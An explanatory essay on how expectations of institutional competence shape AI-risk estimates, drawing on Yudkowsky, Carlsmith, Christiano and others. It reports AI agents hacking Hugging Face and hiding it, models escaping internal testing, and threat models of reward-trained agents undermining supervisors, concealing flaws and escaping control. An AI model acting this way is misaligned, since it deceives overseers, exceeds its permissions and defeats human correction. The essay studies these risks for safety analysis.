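# Civilizational adequacy and the disagreement over AI risk

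## Three forecasts behind an estimate of AI risk

Civilizational adequacy is the degree to which a society's institutions do what a problem requires. People who take AI catastrophe seriously still give very different odds of it, partly because they disagree about how adequate companies and governments will be. Even if two people agree about the technology, the one who expects institutions to use time and warnings well has a reason to worry less than the one who expects institutions to waste them.

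The catastrophe at issue is loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorts expert fears into two kinds: people using powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of the AI. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its nonprofit board in September 2026, explained the second fear in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). Companies train AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to collect as much reward as they can. Such training might produce an agent with goals that were only correlated with reward, and the agent might then seek resources, undermine the people supervising it and hide what it had done. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could be impossible to reverse in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

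Small versions of the behavior have already occurred. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in many cases tried to hide it, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models also got out of internal testing. Nobody knows of any lasting harm from the Hugging Face attack, and Axios noted in September that the 2026 International AI Safety Report had judged AI systems at the time incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The disputed estimates therefore concern systems that do not exist yet, so they have to rest on forecasts.

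### What goes into the number

A risk estimate is a stated probability of AI takeover or extinction. Insiders call it p(doom), and it means little unless the speaker names the event and the date. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a 20% chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to do so at a point when humans can no longer stop them. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails the human future, such as an abhorrent regime in control of the AI. The combined probability is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%, so he could report either 20% or 44%, depending on which event his listener has in mind.

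Three forecasts go into a number like this.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. When AI reaches human level is a separate question, usually called timelines. Alexander measures takeoff from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. His median is four years, with a 25% chance of less than one year and a 25% chance of more than ten. Christiano thinks it could go faster. Once AI does all of AI research, each improvement yields more and better automated researchers, who find the next improvement. If this effect outweighs diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, he wrote, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He called the evidence for this very uncertain.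 Takeoff speed matters to the risk because it limits how long people have to notice problems and react.

Alignment difficulty is how much correct technical work it takes before a very capable AI reliably does what its developers intend. Alexander puts the chance that the first unstoppable AIs will want humanity gone at 20%, given the present level of safety work. He would put it at 50% if companies did only the safety work that ordinary commercial incentives encourage. So on his view, the extra work helps a good deal, but there is not yet enough of it. Both estimates would be low if he thought alignment very easy, and high if he thought it very hard.

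The institutional forecast is a person's prediction of how well companies and governments would use time and warning to reduce AI risk. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI passes the point of no return. If the US had asked for talks on such a pause when he wrote, he would have given them only a 15% chance of success.

People with the same technical beliefs can reach very different risk estimates if they disagree about institutions. Suppose two people both accept Alexander's estimates of a 50% risk with minimal effort and a 20% risk with the present effort. One is 90% confident that companies will keep up the effort under financial and competitive pressure, and arrives at 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%. The other is only 10% confident and arrives at 47%. They disagree only about how companies behave, though they would look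 like opponents on AI risk. With these inputs, even complete confidence in companies leaves the risk at 20%. For someone who puts the risk at 95% at both levels of effort, extra effort by companies changes nothing, and only stopping development would lower the risk.

A crux is a question on which changing your mind would noticeably change your conclusion. A clear one for Alexander is how well AI companies handle alignment. His p(doom) is 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team that its company treats as an afterthought. The other institutional question, whether there will be a pause, matters much less to his estimate. This is a little surprising, because if a pause removed the danger entirely, a 40% chance of one would cut his 20% to 12%. He doesn't make this cut because he thinks pauses are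 likelier in worlds that were already going well, and because a pause mostly postpones the danger. He guesses that the true effect is a few points either way.

### Pessimists and moderates in 2026

Here, a pessimist is someone who thinks the present course will probably lead to AI catastrophe. The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, who made their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A moderate thinks the risk is serious but that catastrophe will more likely than not be avoided. Moderates include Christiano and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind.

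The specialists' disagreement became public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) counted more than 110 million views of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and added a personal estimate, which Nolan (2026) quoted in full in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Issue 81 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* led with the story. Christiano also published his figures in September, and Soares gave his on a podcast that Gioino wrote up in October.

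| Who | Event | Period | Probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares, October 2026 | Humans are no longer around | Ten years | More than 50% | Gioino |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% | Nolan |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% | *Personal statement* |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% | *Personal statement* |

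Some of the gap between 15% and "more than 50%" arises because the forecasts cover different periods. A 15% risk over three years would reach about 42% after ten if it continued at the same average rate. Christiano did not make that extrapolation and might well reject it, since the danger could be concentrated in one transition that people either get through or don't. The event he forecast is also broader than Soares's, because humanity could permanently lose control without everyone dying. Hubinger gave only a minimum, so his figure is compatible with either camp.

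None of these people claims much precision. Christiano said his numbers convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. A five-point difference between two such guesses probably means nothing, but it is still worth explaining why some people expect humanity to survive and others expect it to die out.

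Soares and Yudkowsky argue in their book that a superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. Christiano expects that humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die. These claims are similar, though not identical, so much of the remaining disagreement between Soares and Christiano must be about whether anyone builds such a system soon, whether alignment research gets good enough first, and whether somebody stops development.

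Soares's estimate depends heavily on the last of these. If building superintelligence means almost certain death, then the probability of death within ten years is close to the probability that someone builds it within ten years, which depends on the pace of research and on whether governments step in. Soares told his interviewer that he does not think the outcome is inevitable, and he named two political remedies, treating superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons and cutting off the supply of chips. His estimate of "more than 50%" therefore includes a forecast that governments will probably fail to do this in time.

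Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that doing so would take domestic and international coordination. But he also thinks developers can do a lot to improve matters on their own, by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk. He took the board seat because he believed OpenAI could reduce the danger significantly if it rose to the occasion.

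### The same dispute in 2013

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI just fine, and answered "probably not". He then gathered other people's opinions, but warned in *Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013) that the collection represented no particular group and was weak evidence about the truth. The collection is useful now as a record of the arguments people were making about institutions long before there were AI agents.

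The cryptographer Wei Dai expected that even if AI advanced steadily and people appeared to be making progress in controlling it, some system would eventually cross a threshold and escape control. He thought elites might try to slow AI development at the last minute, but probably too late to make a difference. The economist James Miller feared that rival nations would race to develop AI even if they understood the danger.

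Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed. He thought people had avoided bad outcomes more often than he would have guessed, and pointed out that the world held more than 10,000 nuclear weapons but had used only two. He argued that an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone alive, so even leaders with no interest in the distant future would want to prevent it. He also expected powerful people to be more rational than most, and information about the danger to spread. The Stanford philosopher Ken Taylor drew the opposite lesson from nuclear history, that humanity mishandles powerful technologies because it develops them during its conflicts.

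Christiano was among the optimists in Muehlhauser's collection. In his main scenario, people would see human-level AI coming, perhaps years ahead, and researchers and governments would turn to safety as it approached. Each hard control problem would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes, and developers would have a financial incentive to fix badly controlled systems because they are bad products. He also listed ways this could go wrong. He sounds considerably less confident in his 2026 statement that the industry is not on track, although an assessment of one industry at one moment does not directly test a scenario that covers decades.

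On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed several of the same questions in person with Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI later published a list of their disagreements that all five had approved. According to the list, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues "with useful action", while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

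Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, gives the reasons. Karnofsky, who had called the meeting, began by asking what MIRI was working on and why. Yudkowsky replied that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not particularly expect this to change. Karnofsky hypothesized that once people recognize a technology as dangerous, they respond with a lot of seriousness and cooperation. Yudkowsky brought up the physicist Leo Szilard, whose campaign to get people to take the nuclear chain reaction seriously ended with a letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt paid attention, but Yudkowsky doubted that a president would do so today. Amodei countered that NASA had taken asteroids and space debris seriously, and that he believed DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology out of concern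 for safety. Yudkowsky responded by ranking the topics by how easy they are to understand, from asteroids through global warming, engineered viruses and nanotechnology to AI. He thought governments could understand the risks only up to a point somewhere between engineered viruses and nanotechnology.

Neither side had very good evidence. In Amodei's examples, such as tracking asteroids or turning down a grant, caution required little sacrifice and did not involve restraining a profitable industry. Roosevelt responded to the warning about chain reactions with a program to build the bomb, so even Yudkowsky's example of a government that listens does not show restraint. Later events have weakened the claim that politicians could never grasp the issue. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Axios reported. People still dispute whether understanding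 the issue leads to useful action.

The five men also disagreed about the other two forecasts. On speed, Karnofsky thought it would be best to solve many of the hardest safety problems later, with help from more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that there might be no time left to use such tools once they existed. On alignment, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that pursues smiling faces instead of human happiness and so covers the universe with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found that kind of failure implausible.

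Yudkowsky took the more pessimistic view on all three forecasts. This makes it hard to tell how much each belief contributes to his overall pessimism, since any one of them might account for most of it, and his distrust of institutions might follow from the other two. Amodei was more optimistic about institutions and alignment, yet in 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". If pessimists and moderates agreed on takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, how much of the gap between their risk estimates would remain because of what they expect from companies and governments?

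## What civilizational adequacy means

Yudkowsky gave "adequacy" a technical meaning in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which is mostly not about AI, and people who argue about AI now use the word more loosely. In the preface, which MIRI printed in *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017), he proposed generalizing the economic idea of an efficient market to guess where society will or won't be effective at reaching a widely desired goal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria”*, took the book's question to be when, if ever, it is rational to act as if you know better than the leading experts.

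### Efficiency, exploitability and adequacy

Economists call a price efficient if you can't predict its average movement. Suppose a stock has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put. The expected change is 0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = 0, so you can't profit on average, even though the price has a 50% chance of moving. Efficiency is relative to the observer, since a corporate insider might predict movements that you can't.

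Yudkowsky thinks modern civilization estimates the short-term prices of large stocks better than it estimates anything else. In the book's first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he explains that firms offer people with physics PhDs millions of dollars to work on the problem, and pay them more if they outperform. Traders quickly find out whether they were right. Anyone who spots a small systematic error can make a fortune by trading on it, which corrects the error, and no central authority can veto the correction.

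The housing market lacks some of these features. Yudkowsky imagines a town where 20,000 naive buyers believe that prices can only go up, while 10,000 hedge fund managers expect them to fall. The managers have no way to bet against an individual house, so the naive buyers bid up the 10,000 houses on sale and prices stay too high. This market is inefficient, because a well-informed person can predict the fall, but it is also inexploitable, because the managers can't profit from that prediction.

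Adequacy concerns results instead of prices. Part of a society is adequate at a task if people there have already taken the good opportunities, down to some stated rate of return. In Yudkowsky's example, if there is an obvious way to save 10,000 lives for $100,000 and nobody is using it, that part of society is inadequate at saving lives at that rate. Strictly speaking, then, "our civilization is inadequate" is incomplete until the speaker specifies the inputs and the desired output. Yudkowsky was most interested in cases where many people inside a system would prefer a better result but something about the system blocks it.

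Yudkowsky's opening example was the Bank of Japan, which he believed had cost the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. Investors who agreed with him couldn't profit, because the market had already priced in the bad policy, and their trades would not have changed it. Only the bank's governors could change the policy, and they got no bonus when the economy grew. New leadership started printing money in 2013, and he reported that real growth reached 2.3% after output had been falling.

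Matthew Barnett checked this against official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), and his correction is serious. Output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession, and he found no significant change in the trend afterwards. Barnett didn't think the bank was wrong to print more money, but the episode no longer shows that an outsider had identified a trillion-dollar mistake by the experts. Bad incentives can explain why a mistake persists, but showing that there was a mistake requires separate evidence.

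### Why nobody fixes an inadequate system

The book's main case has better evidence. Some babies can't digest food, so doctors feed them intravenously, and for decades the standard American mixture contained soybean oil as its fat. Many of these babies developed liver damage. Yudkowsky quotes a popular book by Jaminet and Jaminet on a trial in babies whose livers were already damaged. Of the 49 who stayed on soybean oil, 18 died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 who got fish oil. The trial was small, but a difference that large should have quickly prompted a bigger trial. In 2012 only one US hospital, in Boston, could provide a correct mixture, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

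Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures under three headings, and he finds all of them here.

One cause of inadequacy is that the people who make a decision don't benefit from getting it right. Scientists give most of the credit to whoever discovers an effect and little to whoever runs the large, expensive study that confirms it, so few people want to run that study. A doctor who used an unapproved mixture could lose his job.

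Another is that information doesn't reach decision-makers in a form they can trust. Yudkowsky compares this to the used-car market. A buyer who would pay $10,000 for a sound car offers only $8,000, because the car might have a hidden fault. Some honest sellers then withdraw, which makes the remaining cars worse on average and lowers offers further. Warnings have the same problem. So many people demand attention for so many alleged scandals that someone who knows about a real one has no reliable way to prove it.

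The cause he stresses most is a bad equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior, and some equilibria are much worse for everyone than others. In a 2018 podcast, which MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, Yudkowsky gave the example of the classified-ads site Craigslist. Buyers go there because the sellers are there, and vice versa, so even a clearly better site would struggle to attract the first few of either. He had seen something similar in his own field, where in 2017 he often heard from AI researchers who worried about safety but didn't dare say so aloud. Presumably each would have found it easier to speak if the others had spoken first.

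A system with two faults is much harder to repair than one with a single fault. Suppose researchers only want citations, funders only want prestige, and some cheap, lifesaving project offers neither. An altruistic researcher can't find a funder for it, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher. The baby formula faced more than two obstacles, so a charity that paid for a definitive trial would still have had to get past the regulator, the hospitals and the doctors who never read the result.

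Inadequate systems can still improve. Infections from central lines, the tubes that hospitals insert into large veins, used to kill about 60,000 Americans a year, although a five-item checklist that included handwashing could cut infections by half or more. Hospitals took many years to adopt such precautions, and infections then fell by 43% nationwide. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Yudkowsky credits in a note, observed that the Affordable Care Act had tied federal payments to reducing these infections. This incentive was probably one reason for the change, and it didn't require doctors to become wiser or kinder.

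It is easy to take this kind of analysis too far. A later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World* (Yudkowsky, 2017), considers a simpler explanation for the babies' deaths, that their parents don't really care about them. If that were true, few parents would go to extraordinary lengths to get the better mixture, but some drove for hours every month to collect it from Boston. Yudkowsky warns that a sloppy thinker will find inadequacy everywhere, whether or not it is there, and so will learn nothing from finding it.

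### The broader sense

In debates about AI, people usually mean something vaguer. One participant in a 2022 exchange on AI strategy put the question as "Does civilization generally behave sensibly?" This is much broader than operational adequacy, which concerns the security, leadership and practices of a single AI project. It also covers cases that Yudkowsky's analysis was not mainly about, such as a government that fully understood the danger and didn't mind it. That government would not be stuck in a bad equilibrium, because nobody in charge would be trying to reach a better one, but anyone forecasting an AI catastrophe would still have to count it as a failure.

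Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, made the broad idea more exact in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He separates the "problem profile" from the "competence profile". The problem profile is the set of technical facts that nature has fixed, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce AIs that scheme against their developers. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which a civilization would avoid losing control. To get the overall chance of success, you take each possible problem, multiply its probability by the chance that civilization would cope with it, and add up the results:

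P(success) = Σ P(problem) × P(success | problem)

The same institutions can be adequate to an easy problem and inadequate to a hard one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is either easy or hard, and that today's companies and governments would succeed 95% of the time if it is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. Someone who thinks it is 80% likely to be easy would put the chance of success at 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. Someone who thinks it is 20% likely to be easy would put it at 27%. They agree about how well companies and governments would do in each case, but the first will probably call civilization adequate and the second will probably call it hopeless. So a pessimist who says that humanity isn't up to the job may partly be expressing a belief about how hard the job is.

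Carlsmith then asks what competence consists of. In his model each AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three factors matter for this:

- Safety progress extends the range. Researchers might learn to control an AI's motives, for instance, or limit the harm it could do if it misbehaved.
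- Risk evaluation is the ability to tell where the frontier and the edge of the range are, using tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe).
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the next step would leave the range. It may come from one developer's caution, an agreement between several, or a law.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces have slime on them that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely, a weak flashlight to find it with, and a limited amount of patience for standing still while the lamp melts it. A better flashlight won't save them if they refuse to stop, and they may still die if they are patient but can't see the slime. Carlsmith adds a fourth, catch-all factor, "backdrop capacity", meaning how well a civilization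 functions in general. It includes education, trustworthy government and the ability to settle conflicts, and it affects the other three.

Safety progress belongs partly to each of two forecasts that go into a risk estimate, one about the technology and one about companies. It depends on how much work alignment requires, which is a technical matter, and on whether companies pay for that work and do it properly. Company behavior accounts for the whole 30-point gap between Scott Alexander's estimates for minimal and present effort.

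### Competence, coordination and willingness

Carlsmith's factors are jobs that somebody has to do. These jobs can go undone for different reasons, and what would help depends on the reason.

A government may want to prevent a catastrophe but lack the competence to judge a safety claim. For example, a company might submit a long safety case for its next model that some experts find convincing and others find reckless, and the officials can't tell who is right. Louder public warnings would do little good, because the officials already want to act, but hiring people who can evaluate a safety case might help a lot. These hires would not need to solve alignment themselves. Yudkowsky points out that it takes far less work to identify the right expert in an existing dispute than to make an original contribution to a healthy field, though he concedes that many people who try end up trusting faith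 healers.

Two careful companies could both understand the danger and want to slow down, but keep racing because the other does. This is a coordination problem, and more knowledge about the risk won't necessarily solve it. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith analyzes this kind of race between two countries. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither side rushes.

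What you should do also depends on how much you care who wins. Suppose you value a surviving world led by your side at 100, one led by the rival at 50, a shared one at 75 and extinction at 0. If both sides rush, suppose each has an even chance of finishing first. These values are made up, but with Carlsmith's risks they give the following expected payoffs to you:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
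| --- | --- | --- |
| You hold back | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 35 |

You do better by matching your rival, whether it rushes or holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, but both sides prefer restraint. Many people assume that the AI race is instead a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. It could be one, even with the same technology, if you valued the shared world at only 50. Mutual restraint would then be worth 45 to you, which is better than the 35 from a mutual race but worse than the 50 from rushing alone.

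In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Carlsmith warns that if everyone assumes their opponents will defect, that assumption can become self-fulfilling. A pessimistic forecast about institutions could therefore help cause the race it predicts, if enough of the people in charge believed it. By the same logic, two careful companies might both stop if each could reliably confirm that the other had stopped, or if a law bound them both.

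Finally, imagine a capable regulator that prefers growth. Its staff can evaluate a safety case, the law allows them to halt a training run, and there is no foreign rival. They conclude that the new model carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and approve it because they think the economic benefits are worth the risk. Since they lack the will to stop it rather than the ability, better tests would only give them a more precise figure for a risk they have already accepted. Carlsmith notices the same limit when he considers using AI to help bring about a global pause. If humanity could already pause and lacks only the political will, it isn't clear how much AI labor would help.

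A rough way to tell these failures apart is to ask what would change the decision. If an accurate estimate of the risk would make the decision-makers stop, they lacked competence. If they would stop only once they could verify that their rivals had stopped, the problem is coordination. If they would continue in either case, they are unwilling. Some people fit more than one category. An executive who dismisses the risk because believing in it would be expensive seems partly ignorant and partly unwilling, and even he might not know how much of each.

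### Whether competence is general

People who ask whether civilization behaves sensibly tend to assume that it has some overall level of sanity. The assumption has some merit, because a country with honest officials, educated voters and good ways of settling disputes would probably handle most problems better, including AI. This is why Carlsmith includes backdrop capacity. Yudkowsky used to sum up his view as "People are crazy and the world is mad", which sounds like a claim about everything.

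His book suggests otherwise. The same civilization that prices stocks very well also fed soybean oil to babies with failing livers. Even within medicine, Yudkowsky found that the advice he got varied widely in quality. He once feared that his girlfriend had brain damage, but the emergency room staff were unworried, and she turned out to be having a migraine. A dermatologist diagnosed his dandruff as eczema, and eight years later he got rid of it with an antifungal shampoo he had read about online. He concluded that he should check each time rather than always defer to doctors or always distrust them.

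Two anecdotes from one patient prove little, but the history of anesthesia supports the same point on a larger scale. According to an account that Yudkowsky quotes, the death rate from anesthesia held steady for more than two decades, then fell more than a hundredfold after anesthesiologists adopted some fairly simple monitoring standards. They worked in the same hospitals as everyone else, so the general quality of American medicine can't explain why they improved so much. Lawsuits were part of the reason, according to the account. When something went wrong, patients could usually tell which anesthetist was responsible, and they often sued.

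Competence probably has a general component, but it is a weak guide to any particular case. A government's handling of COVID-19 is some evidence about how it would handle AI. It is likely to be more informative to look at who bears the consequences of mistakes in AI, how quickly people find out about the mistakes, and who can correct them.

By these standards, the prospects for AI are mixed. Nobody gets a second try after permanently losing control of a superintelligence, so the feedback that makes stock traders accurate is missing for the most important failure, although smaller incidents provide some. People also don't earn fortunes by correcting overconfident safety cases. But Jonah Sinick argued in 2013 that leaders would be among the victims, which gives them a far larger personal stake than the Bank of Japan's governors had in Japanese growth.

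Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-skepticism even slightly can argue that almost anything is inadequate, and the same must be true of arguments that institutions will cope. He prefers to ask how much work it would take to do better, rather than whether doing better is possible. For AI, the answer also depends on how much time companies and governments would have for that work.

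## Whether the institutional forecast is independent of takeoff speed

If AI improves gradually, people will have years to notice the danger and deal with it, so a slow takeoff might seem like a good reason for optimism. Whether it is depends on what they do with those years. A simple condition for things going well keeps the two questions apart:

T × u ≥ D

Takeoff speed mostly sets T, the number of years between the first AI that is useful for studying the problem and the first AI that nobody could stop if it had the wrong goals. Alignment difficulty sets D, the work that alignment needs, measured in years of full effort by the leading developers. The institutional forecast is a forecast of u, the share of T, from 0 to 1, that companies and governments turn into effective safety work.

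The condition is crude, partly because some research has to wait for other research, so effort and time aren't fully interchangeable. But it still shows what a forecast of speed leaves out. Suppose a slow takeoff lasts four years, which is Scott Alexander's median, and a fast one lasts one year. Suppose also that an adequate response uses 60% of the time, an inadequate one uses 10%, and alignment is moderately hard, with D at one year. These last three numbers are invented.

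| | Adequate response (u = 0.6) | Inadequate response (u = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow takeoff (T = 4) | 2.4 years of work: ends well | 0.4 years: ends badly |
| Fast takeoff (T = 1) | 0.6 years: ends badly | 0.1 years: ends badly |

Only a slow takeoff with an adequate response ends well. If alignment needed half a year of work, a fast takeoff with an adequate response would end well too, but a slow takeoff with an inadequate response would still end badly. Institutions would make no difference if alignment needed only a month of work, since all four cases would end well. They would also make no difference if it needed five years, because even a civilization that wasted no time would get only four years of work out of a four-year takeoff, so all four cases would end badly.

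### Why someone can expect a slow takeoff and still be a pessimist

The argument for independence has four steps:

1. Time doesn't use itself. It reduces the risk only if somebody spends it on safety work.
2. The speed of AI progress doesn't settle how much of the time people spend that way. Money, competition, law and the beliefs of the people in charge matter too.
3. So a slow takeoff is compatible with a low u.
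4. If u is low enough, T × u falls short of D even when T is large.

I find no contradiction, then, in expecting a slow takeoff and a catastrophe.

Some people do hold this combination of views. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), an essay on whether AI abilities will grow smoothly or jump, expected AI to go from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in a year or two, and expected people to squander two years. The commenter argued that the safety problems wouldn't have easy solutions, that two years is too short for hard ones, and that competition would rule out a pause. Only the last reason is about institutions. The first two amount to D being large compared with T, so "squandered" makes the view sound more institutional than it is.

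Yudkowsky's position is ambiguous in the same way, and two second-hand accounts of it from a 2025 online exchange differ. A critic took him to believe that humanity would lose even if it paused for ten years and could use human-level AI for alignment research throughout, which would make D enormous. Someone more sympathetic thought he would still bet on losing but would see noticeably better odds, because he is pessimistic partly because he expects researchers not to do the work needed to control such AIs in the long term. On this account, much of the trouble is u.

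### If alignment were only as hard as the steam engine

If institutions can waste any amount of time, they could fail even at an easy problem. Evan Hubinger doubts they would. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo program, or solving P versus NP, a famously hard problem in computer science. If developers only have to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect, alignment is at the steam-engine end, and Hubinger wrote, "I don't expect us to fail there." He is still very worried because he thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo.

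A 2026 reply argued that humanity can't handle the steam engine either, unless companies and governments start taking extinction more seriously. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot left out the brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove into a wall. Inventors could learn from such mistakes because they didn't kill everybody.

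The reply describes two ways to fail. In one, a developer aligns a model that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous and then scales it up. The old methods stop working for reasons that a little tinkering could address, but the model hides the problem and escapes before anyone can fix it. In the other, the developer knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work because a competitor might get there first or the chief executive wants power.

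The second story is purely an institutional failure and a good counterexample to the idea that a small D guarantees safety. The first is less convincing as a reply to Hubinger. A problem that you must solve on the first try, against an opponent that hides your mistakes, is much harder than building a steam engine, so this story is mostly a reason to think D is larger than it looks. The reply gives a self-described off-the-cuff estimate of about a 10% chance of extinction even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

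### Whether a slow takeoff improves the response

The independence argument assumes u is the same at any takeoff speed. But a slow takeoff produces evidence that might make people work harder. *Continuity Assumptions* gives an example in which developers keep testing a model for deception as they train it. If abilities grow smoothly, the model won't go from being very bad at deception to being deadly in one step. At some point it will try to deceive people and do it badly. The developers can then try remedies, show the results to skeptics, and slow down or stop.

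Critics of MIRI made a similar case in the 2025 exchange, objecting that MIRI's account of the danger left out a period, perhaps several years long, when AIs would be about as good as people at most work but not yet far better. The importance of AI would be much more obvious during that period. Researchers could study when AIs turn against their developers, and could have the AIs work on alignment under close supervision. One critic thought that a three-year period of this kind would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

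A threefold reduction would take a 60% risk down to 20%, which is enough to turn a pessimist into a moderate. The critic offered the figure as a personal judgment, without a calculation, and it combines several effects. A longer window raises T, a more alarmed public may raise u, and AI researchers may get more done each year. Some of these would help even if governments did nothing, so the threefold figure doesn't measure how much better institutions would behave.

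MIRI's defenders replied that people who count on the window are too confident about what it will look like. One thought that the various hopes for it would tend to fail together, so adding up their chances overstates the total. Another compared AI to a dragon raised in your city. Experience with a harmless baby dragon may not carry over to an adult that can burn the city down, and you face that problem whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. In terms of the condition, work on weak AIs may not count toward D.

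A critic answered that the two situations might be similar enough, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. AIs might also start plotting long before they could win, which would give developers time to find out what stops them. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 supports part of this, because OpenAI's agents broke out and tried to hide it while they were far too weak to take over. But as the dragon comparison was meant to show, nobody knows whether a remedy that worked on those agents would work on a superintelligence.

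### How much time there is now

A very fast takeoff leaves institutions little time to act. If T is four years, raising u from 10% to 90% adds 3.2 years of safety work, but if T is one month, it adds about three and a half weeks. As one reader of *Continuity Assumptions* pointed out, what matters is whether the change comes faster than people can respond. Institutions can still make a difference by preparing for a takeoff or refusing to start one, so even someone who expects a very fast takeoff needs to forecast what institutions will do beforehand.

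METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives evidence that T may be short. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration. When it included models from other companies, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

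The result surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

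The speed-up might not compound. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents weren't good enough then to have caused it. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, so Anthropic may just have got the same one-time boost later. METR saw internal evidence that could help decide between these explanations, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check.

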